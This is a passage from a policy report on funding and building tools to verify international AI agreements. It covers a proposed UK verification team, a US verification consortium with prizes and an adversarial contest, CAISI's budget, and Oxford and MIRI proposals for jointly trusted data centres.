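Milton wants AISI to start by reviewing existing projects, such as Amodo's pilot. A published review would be the first public work on these schemes with a government collaborator. AISI would also ask the labs which verification projects they most want finished, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both expressed interest. It would then give early grants to companies, charities and universities, possibly with ARIA or private donors.

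The central proposal is a permanent engineering team inside AISI, working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Working with the NCSC is the strongest part of the proposal, because AISI already does so and could use the NCSC's experience of state hacking in red-teaming.

The team would also run joint experiments in which labs and other governments test the tools. Milton suggests running some of these experiments in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres, and on public machines such as the Isambard supercomputer in Bristol. The experiments would follow the model of Britain's practice inspections before the chemical weapons treaty.

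Isambard is the easier place to start because the government paid for it. It has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, over 300 times as many as Lucid's testbed, so engineers could use it to find out what goes wrong when they install equipment on hundreds of servers. Scientists would lose access to part of the machine during that work.

Private data centre owners would need a reason to take part. The government could offer one by making hosting a verification trial one of the tests in its Data Centre Covenant, though it has not proposed this. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) describes the covenant as a set of tests for strategic data centres, including what they contribute to communities and the economy.

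### What £10 million would buy

Milton says a £10 million project would immediately put Britain in the lead. AISI spends that much in about eight weeks. A team of 15 would double the number of full-time engineers Milton counted worldwide. If each engineer costs £150,000 a year, the team would cost £6.75 million over three years, leaving £3.25 million for equipment, enough for one state-of-the-art rack.

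£10 million would not pay for everything in the proposal. It is less than half of what the Institute for Progress wanted for a single prototype programme, and Milton's list also includes grants and international experiments. AISI would have to choose between these projects or find partners to share the cost. Another government could easily match £10 million, so an early British lead might not last.

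Amodo would benefit at almost every step. It could apply for the grants and supply equipment for the experiments, and it has offered the use of its own cluster. Even an unpaid review would be valuable, because few startups can tell customers that a government institute has examined their product. This conflict of interest is better handled by controlling how AISI spends the money than by rejecting the idea. AISI could hold open competitions, publish its reviews whatever they find, and keep the staff who test Amodo's equipment away from decisions about Amodo's grants.

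The economic case is weaker than the security case. Milton thinks companies supplying verification equipment may become very valuable, and that Britain needs a stake in AI that does not depend on training the best models. But most of the data centres that would buy the equipment are abroad, and the American and Chinese governments may insist on domestic suppliers. A finance ministry that funded the team mainly to create exports could be disappointed even if the technology worked.

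### The Alignment Project as a model

AISI already runs a fund that combines money from governments, companies and charities. The Alignment Project pays for research into making AI systems behave as their designers intend. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. (DSIT is the government department responsible for AISI.)

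The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, the charity Schmidt Sciences and ARIA. Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund, which have both invested in Lucid, also joined. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. Startups could seek venture capital from the private backers.

Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million and the fund had chosen its first 60 projects, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is an average of at most £450,000 per project, similar to most of the company and university grants in the 2024 flexHEG round.

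The fund shows that competing labs will put money into a project that a government institute leads. Its outside advisory board includes Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, so a similar board could judge at least some verification research. But the board only advises, and labs have little to fear from alignment research, which may improve their products. A verification fund would pay people to find out how a lab could cheat, so its board would need to control the money.

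Verification researchers cannot apply to the existing fund. AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits it to risks from misaligned AI systems, which may themselves take dangerous actions. A network tap, by contrast, is meant to catch a dishonest owner, whose AI may be following instructions. The fund is also closed. AISI had expected to reopen it in summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely that year. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants, but these would suit work on cryptographic proofs better than engineering at a company like Amodo.

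The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its first cohort. At that pace, a verification fund that opened in January 2027 would have its first cohort in August.

### Nvidia's computing pledge

In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* reports that the company will provide $50 million worth a year through British cloud companies. The recipients include projects led by Oxford and University College London, as well as Imperial College London. The pledge is for the safety and security of AI agents, particularly the security of large models and robotics, but Nvidia did not mention AI verification.

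Some verification research could still fit. A university that studies the security of large models might use the time to test DiFR on more kinds of chip, or to reduce the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require.

Teams building hardware would benefit more from a few racks they could take apart than from cloud time, especially if Nvidia also supplied technical documents and signed the teams' experimental firmware. This would cost far less than $250 million, but it would expose Nvidia's designs to people looking for faults.

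### The Manchester Compact

The British government has given more attention to the diplomacy than to the tools. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree during its presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
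- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third aim is the closest to verification. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* describes it as "independent verification of development". However, an audit based on a lab's own records might satisfy Downing Street's wording, as it might satisfy the White House agreement with AI companies.

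Burnham announced no money for verification tools. Downing Street points instead to £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. Milton's suggested £10 million would be 2% of the £500 million.

Early funding is important because the leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Lucid's testbed is not due to finish until around the start of 2028, but AISI could probably review Amodo's pilot before the summit. That would at least give negotiators a government's opinion of one working system. Otherwise they will have to rely on papers and suppliers' claims to decide which promises can be checked.

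AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It could use them to prepare for verification at little cost, for example by asking labs to keep records that an outsider could later compare with hashes from a tap. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that Burnham, in a speech at the United Nations in September, praised the small working groups that the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis. A similar group could work out which of the compact's promises need technical checks.

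A compact with real limits would need American support, which is doubtful. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes President Trump as writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president. If the compact failed, the tools from British research could still be useful for a later agreement.

### Can a middle power do this?

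The mutual suspicion that matters most is between the United States and China, and Britain is a third party with no leading AI developer to protect. It has also brought the two countries together before, when both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which Britain organised. Burnham has described Britain as an "honest broker".

But Britain is much closer to Washington than to Beijing. Burnham announced a new AI partnership with the United States in the same speech that offered Britain as a broker. In October Britain also renewed a partnership with Canada. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* says the two countries will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States.

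Two of the main arguments for a British team conflict. The NCSC's connection to GCHQ makes it a good attacker but would also make China hesitate to trust it. If the NCSC found a way through a network tap, Chinese officials would reasonably wonder whether it had kept something back for British and American spies.

Distrust matters less for research than for inspections. A Chinese laboratory can rebuild a published design and test it without trusting its designers. Britain could therefore do a lot of useful engineering even if China never accepted a British inspector.

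Britain also depends on American companies and the goodwill of the US government. In September 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US officials had cleared them. It reversed the policy after British lobbying, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the access would last, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements with the labs, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

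A verification team would be less exposed to such decisions at first, because it could test recomputation on models that anyone can download. Later it would need the labs' help to try the tools on production software and very large clusters. Five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), so Britain could develop a good system and have no authority to install it in most of the places that matter.

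Britain does not control chip design, but this matters less now that much verification work has moved outside the chip. Milton also points to chip expertise around Cambridge, including CHERI, a processor design that restricts which parts of memory a program can reach, and lowRISC, which develops open-source chips. A recomputation server built from open designs would be easier for both sides to inspect, though they would still have to check that the factory had followed them. The government is giving £18 million to a chip design academy, which could train people for this work but will not produce a competitor to Nvidia.

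Britain could reduce its dependence on Washington by sharing the work with other middle powers. In April 2026 the government said it would cooperate on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, which could each contribute engineers, data centres or people to test the system by attacking it. A joint experiment among these allies would be fairly easy to arrange and reveal practical problems, such as how long an inspection takes. But China would have to take part to reproduce the suspicion between rivals that made the 1988 nuclear experiment valuable. Britain could begin by publishing the test plan for a trial on Isambard and inviting Chinese researchers to propose attacks, without giving them access to the machine.

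## The proposed US AI Verification Consortium

The United States, unlike Britain, is home to the companies that design the chips, run the largest clouds and train the leading models. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress proposed bringing these companies into an AI Verification Consortium, or AIVEC, a partnership between industry, philanthropy and the US government. AIVEC would try to have verification equipment ready in case governments suddenly needed it.

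The government's co-leader would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models. By early December, nobody appeared to have set up the consortium, and CAISI had no permanent director.

### Who would do what

The consortium would begin by deciding which claims about AI computing its members want to verify, and by when. It would then plan the research, give grants to technical teams and advise American diplomats on which promises the tools could check.

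| Job | Who would pay | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testbeds | AI labs and large cloud companies, by providing hardware | They already own the chips |
| Simple prizes | Philanthropists | They pay only if someone succeeds |
| Adversarial contest | Industry for the clusters; philanthropists and perhaps federal agencies for the rest | Teams need expensive hardware and a research budget |
| Verifiable data centre | Industry, cloud companies and nonprofits | The parts have to work together in a real building |
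| Complete prototypes | DARPA | It has national security expertise |
| Underlying science | National Science Foundation (NSF) | It works with scientists in many fields |

CAISI would contribute authority more than money. The Institute for Progress thinks that competing labs may cooperate closely only if the government leads, and that the government can say which claims an international agreement would have to cover. Government involvement from the start would also make the technology look more viable.

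The proposal relies on the companies to donate hardware for the testbeds but includes no way to make them do so. A testbed is only useful for verification if engineers can tamper with it and sometimes break it, so the donors would have to accept losing some of the hardware.

### Prizes for solving a defined problem

The consortium would offer simple prizes for problems whose solution a judge can recognise. The organisers would publish a target, anyone could enter, and the funder would pay whoever reached it. The organisers would provide no hardware and no money in advance, so they would not have to choose between applicants.

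The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 lets the heads of federal agencies run prize competitions with private money and have a nonprofit administer them. CAISI could therefore put its name to a prize that a foundation pays for.

One suggested prize would reward cheaper cryptographic proofs. The industry-funded ZPrize competitions gave out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. According to the Institute for Progress, average gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, with improvements of up to 150 times in one category, and all the entries are open source. Anthropic's FlashProve costs about 70 to 95 times as much as ordinary inference. An 11.3-fold gain would reduce that to about 6 to 8 times, but an already optimised system may not have that much room for improvement.

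Anthropic released FlashProve in November without any prize, so a prize for speed alone might now pay for progress that would have happened anyway. A better target would be a fast proof for the floating-point models that labs serve, since FlashProve and Sable both prove a whole-number version of the model.

Another suggestion is to work out what a data centre is doing from its power use, temperature and similar readings. The institute says this may be trivial if nobody is trying to hide anything, and wants the prize to reward methods that resist tampering. Kimpson's experiment at Amodo supports that choice, because a little hidden training in the reference recording was enough to stop the software from detecting such training. Judges could test entries on similar recordings that the teams have not seen.

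Simple prizes suit programmers and mathematicians, who can work cheaply until they win. Prizes are much less useful to a company building network taps, which would have to pay for engineers and equipment with no guarantee of recovering the money.

### A contest that rewards cheating

The more ambitious prize is an "adversarial grand challenge", in which teams make agreements with one another and then try to break them. Lucid Computing is among those developing the idea. It would work as follows:

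1. The consortium asks AI labs and governments which agreements they might want in future.
2. Teams apply with designs for a verification system. They could come from AI companies or from national institutes such as AISI.
3. Judges look for weaknesses on paper and choose the best designs.
4. Each winning team gets full control of a small cluster, using less than one megawatt, and a budget for research. It runs real AI work on the cluster.
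5. The teams enter a series of mock agreements.
6. A team wins a prize by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team broke one.

Suppose two teams agree to do only inference, but the first hides a small training run among its ordinary requests. The second team wins the prize if it can prove this from network records and power readings. If nobody can, the first team wins, and everyone learns of a weakness that a government might have exploited.

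Each team may install whatever it likes on its own cluster but needs the other team's consent to put equipment on that team's cluster, so negotiating access is part of the contest. A team that refuses every tap and meter would be hard to catch, but others might refuse to sign an agreement with it.

The mock agreements would vary greatly in how hard they are to verify. One might ban training, and another might ban running a particular set of model weights. A much harder one would allow reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, only if its purpose was to make a model safer. The Institute for Progress says that agreement may be impossible to verify even in principle.

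To award a prize for undetected cheating, the organisers would have to know what each cluster really ran, so each team should have to give the judges a sealed description of its plan before it starts. They would also need a penalty for false accusations because, with ten teams, one that accused the other nine every week would occasionally be right.

The institute names CAISI as both the head of the competition and a possible contestant, which creates a conflict of interest. An outside panel would be a better judge, and the proposal allows for one.

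The review on paper in step three matters because some attacks will not show up in a contest. Teams are unlikely to blackmail a rival's technician or put a back door in a chip at the factory, but a panel can ask whether a design would survive such attacks. The contest cannot replace attacks by intelligence agencies, but it would let engineers find and fix ordinary weaknesses before those agencies spend time on the system.

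### What the hardware would cost

The Institute for Progress gives no total cost for the consortium, but the hardware prices it lists are enough to draw up a rough budget for the grand challenge. They range from hundreds of thousands of dollars for a server to tens of millions for an ideal prototyping cluster.

If, for example, ten teams each got one rack, at over $3 million a rack, the hardware would cost more than $30 million. Employing five engineers per team for two years, at $300,000 a year each, would add another $30 million. The contest would then cost over $60 million, not counting electricity, buildings, judges or prizes.

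One rack per team is also near the small end of what the institute has in mind. A cluster drawing just under one megawatt could run several hundred chips like Nvidia's B200.

The main constraint may be engineers rather than hardware. Ten teams of five would need 50 engineers, which is about as many people as the institute counts in the whole field and more than three times Milton's figure for full-time engineers. The first contest would probably have to be smaller or recruit most of its contestants from computer security and chip design. Three teams with a rack each would need 15 engineers and about $9 million of hardware.

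Starting with servers would cut the cost further. If a server costs $300,000, ten would cost $3 million, which is less than donors gave in the 2024 flexHEG round. Teams could use them to test attestation, power meters and memory wipes, but would learn little about the heavy traffic between machines in a large training run.

### A verifiable data centre and a secure one

After the testbeds and prizes, the consortium would build a pilot data centre in which all the parts work together. Its members would have to agree on one complete design and show that it can run advanced models at a reasonable cost. The Institute for Progress expects this to take several pilot projects. It also wants intelligence agencies to try to defeat the resulting system.

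The institute does not estimate the cost of this data centre, but it gives estimates from RAND, a research nonprofit, for something that sounds similar: $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a version large enough for an enterprise. These estimates cover security, not verification.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a building that protects trained models from the most capable foreign intelligence services. The design divides the computers into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Engineers prove mathematically that the most sensitive components behave as intended. RAND says operators could build such a centre now with proven technology, but limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry make it unsuitable for most commercial work.

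Security protects a data centre's owner, whereas verification has to check whether the owner is breaking the rules. A government could keep every foreign spy out of RAND's secure data centre and still use it to break a treaty, and the security would make the violation especially hard for other countries to discover.

The two aims can also conflict. A network tap or an inspector's computer gives an attacker another way in, and the attacker might be an insider or an AI model running in the building. The Institute for Progress therefore recommends separate facilities, with as much verification in the secure one as its security allows. No commercial AI data centre is close to RAND's standard, so this recommendation would not stop companies from adding verification equipment to their existing data centres.

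RAND's figures are still useful as a rough guide, because a recomputation server would need similar one-way connections and carefully proved software. In those figures, the larger enterprise version costs about seven times as much as the proof of concept. A foundation might pay for the proof of concept, but the enterprise version would cost more than ten times Milton's estimate of everything the field had spent by August 2026.

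### Separate programmes at DARPA and the NSF

The Institute for Progress also wants DARPA and the NSF to run their own programmes. Following the precedent of Project Vela, DARPA would fund complete prototypes that let AI companies prove how they use their computing power without exposing secrets. The NSF would fund the science behind them. These programmes would deliberately duplicate some of the consortium's work, because the institute thinks the matter is urgent enough to justify several attempts at once.

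The NSF option may be the easier of the two to start. The agency has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, so Congress would not have to approve anything new. X-Labs are independent research organisations that take on technical problems too large for a university laboratory and too far from the market for a company. The mature prototype that the institute priced at about $30 million over three years would use roughly 7% of the X-Labs money in each of those years.

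Other fields will want that money too. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in scientific research, but *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. An NSF manager with a shrinking budget may struggle to justify spending on equipment to verify a treaty that nobody is negotiating.

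If a tool looked commercially promising, either agency could fund it with a Small Business Innovation Research grant, which helps startups develop products before they can sell them. Amodo's American competitors could use these grants for products like a network tap that also detects stolen data.

### The Federation of American Scientists' earlier proposal

A similar proposal appeared more than a year earlier. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo that recommended a consortium of government, AI companies and universities, with DARPA and the NSF in charge. The memo was broader in scope, covering why AI models behave unexpectedly, how to secure the hardware they run on, and how to manage large numbers of AI agents. Its stated priorities did not include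 checking the claims of a rival who may be cheating.

Kraprayoon was more specific than the Institute for Progress about what companies would get in return. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. They would keep full commercial rights to the inventions, though the government could use the inventions for its own purposes, and government-funded researchers would work on their problems. This could help recruit companies, but the exchange works better for security research than for verification. A lab benefits directly from stronger defences against hackers, while a tool that catches labs cheating is most useful to it when installed at other labs.

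The 2025 memo also suggested advance market commitments for some security technologies, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone succeeds in making it. A company with a working network tap has nobody to sell it to. Grants and prizes don't solve this problem, but a purchase commitment could. For example, the government might promise to buy 1,000 taps for its own data centres if they survive an attack by the National Security Agency (NSA). The Institute for Progress recommends such commitments for antiviral drugs, but not for verification equipment.

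The most expensive item in the memo, at about $40 million a year, was a fellowship for researchers and managers of small, fast grants. It could begin as a $5–10 million pilot. Kraprayoon thought agencies could start by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research money, without a new law. No such consortium appears to have followed, which suggests that legal power to act was not enough.

### CAISI's money and staff

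Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The illustrative hardware for ten teams would therefore cost three times CAISI's annual budget. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to members of Congress, reports that CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), received $1.85 billion, of which $55 million was for AI.

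Almost everyone who has proposed a figure wants more:

| Source of the figure | Annual budget for CAISI |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| House bill H.R. 9363, as of July 2026 | $20 million |
| NIST's plan for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million |
| Institute for Progress | at least $84 million |
| Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor | about $100 million |

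The institute's $84 million is for all of CAISI's work, with a staff of 184, and the consortium would be only one part of that work. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) presented the increase to $28 million alongside a cut in NIST's laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million. CAISI would therefore grow while the scientists around it lost funding, including people whose knowledge of measurement and hardware security would be useful for verification.

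None of this money had arrived by 8 November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put the budget at $10 million. On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill co-written by Obernolte before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The bill would provide CAISI with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Laws of this type usually set an upper limit on funding, and Congress still has to grant the money in a separate spending bill.

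CAISI's leadership has been even less stable than its funding. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been doing the job since. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models.

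CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people think this could bring the office more attention and money. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress its findings to please the technology industry.

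Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But AISI has more than three times as many people, and no law requires American labs to listen to CAISI. CAISI would therefore struggle to take on a consortium of the world's most valuable companies.

### What else Washington has done

Most federal action since August has concerned the security of AI systems, model testing or chip exports. NIST invited comments until 25 September on draft guidance for protecting AI data centres. The guidance is voluntary, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST publications became conditions in government contracts. A future NIST standard for network taps or power meters could become compulsory in the same way, at least for companies that want to sell computing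 to the government.

Some bills could create demand for verification without paying for it. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily show the government a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced on 10 November, that would make NSA reviews compulsory for powerful models. Once the NSA had approved a model, it would have reason to check that the company was actually serving that model, and it could use provable inference to do so.

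Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Auditors would need to know how a lab divides its computing between research and serving customers, and Amodo's pilot tests a similar claim. The bill's text could still change substantially. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but they will need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new laws as uncertain.

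Neither DARPA nor the NSF appears to have announced a verification programme, and no bill mentioned here contains money for one.

### Should taxpayers pay before there is a treaty?

The Institute for Progress argues that the public should buy verification equipment before there is an agreement to check, because without better tools, an agreement reached in an emergency would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) similarly says that verification tools would let the data centres turn back on. On that view, even people who oppose slowing AI development have a reason to want the tools.

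Fist and colleagues aim for policies that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out to be less dangerous than they fear. Simple prizes easily meet this standard because funders pay only for success. Testbeds probably meet it too, since the racks can be used for other research afterwards. A full-size verifiable data centre is harder to justify before at least two governments have said what they want to verify, because engineers could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the wrong design.

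Daley (2026) draws on the history of arms control in *Proving the Negative* to warn that better monitoring can also raise new doubts between rivals, and the consortium would have little influence on that.

### The companies' influence

Labs and cloud companies would help lead the consortium, choose its goals and supply its hardware. They could steer it as easily as they could steer research they pay for directly, for example by donating hardware only for the projects they like.

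The law on federal prizes usefully forbids agencies to give private donors special consideration in return for donations, but it would not cover the consortium's grants or its choice of goals. Putting CAISI in charge would normally add another protection, but that protection is weak while critics suspect that CAISI may defer to the industry. Philanthropists could strengthen it by agreeing to fund prizes only if judges from outside the companies set the targets and publish every result.

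### Speed and politics

Federal procurement is slow. If CAISI had to wait for the fiscal 2028 budget, its money would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest. Kraprayoon suggests using an existing legal power, Other Transaction Authority, which frees agencies from many of the usual contracting rules. The NSF can also make small, fast grants. One of its earlier fast-grant programmes linked more than 10% of its projects to transformative results, a high rate for risky research.

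The political obstacles are harder to fix. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House in January that the administration continued "to push back against global AI governance" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Under the June executive order, the testing framework does not authorise compulsory licensing. It would be awkward to ask this administration for a programme whose stated purpose is to make an international slowdown possible.

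Still, the consortium would do research and would have no power to limit what anyone builds. Kratsios also told lawmakers in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". An administration that wants strong export controls and secure data centres might accept much of the same engineering for those purposes. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the president's movement, has recommended a CAISI budget as large as the one the Institute for Progress wants.

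### A consortium without the government

If the US government does nothing, philanthropists could set up the consortium. The Institute for Progress accepts this as a possible structure, although it thinks government involvement will probably be crucial. Private donors could pay for the simple prizes immediately and for a small testbed soon after. The hardware for a three-rack contest would cost about as much as Longview was prepared to spend in its 2025 call.

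The institute acknowledges that American involvement could make foreign governments trust the tools less, but it would rather start quickly than wait for international support. A private consortium might have an advantage abroad, because Chinese engineers would probably find it easier to join a contest run by a charity than one run by an office that reports to the White House. American export controls could still limit which hardware they could use.

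The harder parts would have to wait. A charity can ask labs to donate racks, but it cannot offer them legal protection or government contracts in return, and it cannot bring in the NSA's attackers. Its most practical course would be to run the early contests, publish the results, and reserve a board seat for CAISI.

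## The Oxford proposal for a data centre that rival states both trust

A consortium led by the US government could develop verification tools, but China would be very unlikely to let American computers read the secret data behind its AI. In a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues propose that rivals build the most sensitive part of the system together. Simple devices in each side's data centres would record fingerprints of the computations run there. A jointly controlled data centre would then check the secret data behind those fingerprints and release only the result of the check. Nobody appears to have started building such a data centre.

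Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, that better algorithms will keep reducing the number of chips needed, and that a treaty may have to cover the secret AI work of armies and intelligence agencies.

### How a check would work

Suppose the United States and China agree to keep certain virology data out of their models, and the United States wants to check a training run in China. Devices on the Chinese data centre's network hash the traffic during the run, as the taps in Amodo's pilot do, and both governments receive the hashes. The Chinese operator later sends its encrypted records to the joint facility in a third country. Computers there decrypt the records and confirm that they match the hashes.

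The United States supplies the test, perhaps an AI system that searches the training data for banned material. It keeps part of the test secret, because a developer that knew exactly what the test looked for could disguise the data. China reviews the program before it runs, in case someone has written it to smuggle out secrets. Both governments then learn whether the training run passed, and the facility deletes the data.

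China cannot fully review a test that is partly secret. Harack and colleagues suggest running published tests on the secret parts to confirm that they do what the Americans say, but whether this would work is an open research question.

If the software gives an unclear answer, human assessors could read the data inside the facility. Each assessor would send out a single yes or no, possibly by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside. Unlike a computer's memory, an assessor's can't be wiped, so in the most sensitive cases assessors might have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think that would be unworkable in most circumstances.

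The scheme is also not enough on its own for models that use the internet or other outside tools, because data can enter and leave that way. Many AI agents browse the web and run other software, so governments would need additional checks for these agents.

### Who would build and run it

Engineers from both countries would test the devices at a joint site, because a government that tested one in private could also tamper with it. Inspectors would then visit each data centre to check its equipment and cables. They would return at random times, when they suspected a violation, and when the owner wanted to replace something. Replacements could be frequent, since AI chips often fail.

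A neutral country or an international institution would control the joint data centre, but both rivals would monitor and guard it. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might keep the power to wipe or destroy the computers if, for example, the host country's army seized the building. Several facilities in different countries would prevent any one host from gaining influence by threatening to close its site.

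| Part | Who would control it | Who would staff it | Likely payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices in existing data centres | The data centre's owner, under the rival's monitoring | The owner's technicians and the rival's inspectors | The owner, or its government |
| Site for testing devices | Both governments | Engineers from both sides | Both governments |
| Joint data centre | A neutral country or international institution | Staff whom both sides accept | The governments in the agreement |
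| Inspections | The government doing the checking | Its own inspectors | That government |

The payers in the table are inferred from who controls and benefits from each part. A trial facility might cost roughly the $37–50 million that RAND estimates for a proof of concept of a highly secure data centre, plus the cost of jointly inspecting every component. Two governments could easily afford that. A foundation could pay for the design work but could not give the finished building the legal protection it would need.

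Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly begin immediately, but they say some security problems have no publicly known robust solution. For instance, disconnecting the facility from the internet would protect it from hackers. But both governments would still need a live view of the building to be sure nobody was tampering with it, and any connection that carries monitoring data out could also carry secrets.

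### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give a separate estimate for designing and implementing each mechanism:

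| Mechanism | Estimated time | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips and their owners | Under 1 year | Congress is considering one for exported chips |
| Inspectors counting chips | Under 1 year | No agreement provides for it |
| Limits on traffic between groups of chips | 1–2 years | Still a proposal |
| Location checks using timed replies | 2–4 years | Nvidia's software covers over 100,000 chips, without treaty-grade security |
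| Recomputation | 1–5 years | Amodo is building a pilot |
| Jointly trusted data centre | 1–6 years | Still a proposal |
| FlexHEGs | 2–5 years | Researchers have built some of the parts |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these time estimates, which are not forecasts. They assume that governments care about the problem as much as the United States cared about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the estimated times begin only once governments reach that level of commitment.

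They rate each of the last three mechanisms as needing some innovation, which they think fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. If one mechanism took 200 experts a full year, the 15 full-time engineers Milton counted would need about 13 years to do the same work.

MIRI and Oxford disagree most about the joint data centre, for which MIRI's upper estimate is twice Oxford's. Scher and Thiergart worry that any of its chip suppliers could have introduced a back door, and that building confidence in the hardware might take years of collaboration. Harack and colleagues themselves write that no civilian AI data centre is believed to withstand serious attacks by a state skilled in hacking, and that robust security will take years. Their one-year figure makes more sense for an emergency arrangement with weaker security, perhaps with staff who live on site and have little outside contact.

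The estimates are not independent, since Aaron Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report. MIRI has a reason to present verification as feasible because it wants to halt development of more powerful AI, yet its estimates are more cautious than the Oxford report's. In March 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of its report still listed secure chips and trusted computing as research targets, but said inspections could begin almost immediately.

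Baker and colleagues call for investment, pilot programmes and red-teaming, all of which would have to fit into this time. Companies and intelligence agencies are among the possible attackers for the red-teaming. It makes sense to finish this work before mass production, because a flaw discovered later would already be in every data centre. If a pilot and serious red-teaming each took a year, Oxford's upper estimate would leave one year for manufacture and installation. Scher and Thiergart think making enough sensors for the world's AI chips could alone take many months or a couple of years.

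Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and need little new technology, so governments could start using them before all the hardware is ready. But nobody knows how well they would work against a government whose staff are loyal and practised at lying.

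### What no single funder can buy

A grant can pay for the design of a verification device, but both governments must also believe that the finished device matches the design. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. The known way to inspect all of them is to photograph each layer and then strip it off, which destroys the chip. There is no known way to prove that another chip is identical to the one destroyed.

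Harack and colleagues suggest making the devices with older chip technology, because engineers can inspect older chips more easily or the rivals can manufacture them together. These chips may be too slow for the busiest networks. Alternatively, each side and a neutral country could supply one device each to hash the same traffic, and an alarm would go off if the hashes disagreed. The gateway proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is still a schematic design.

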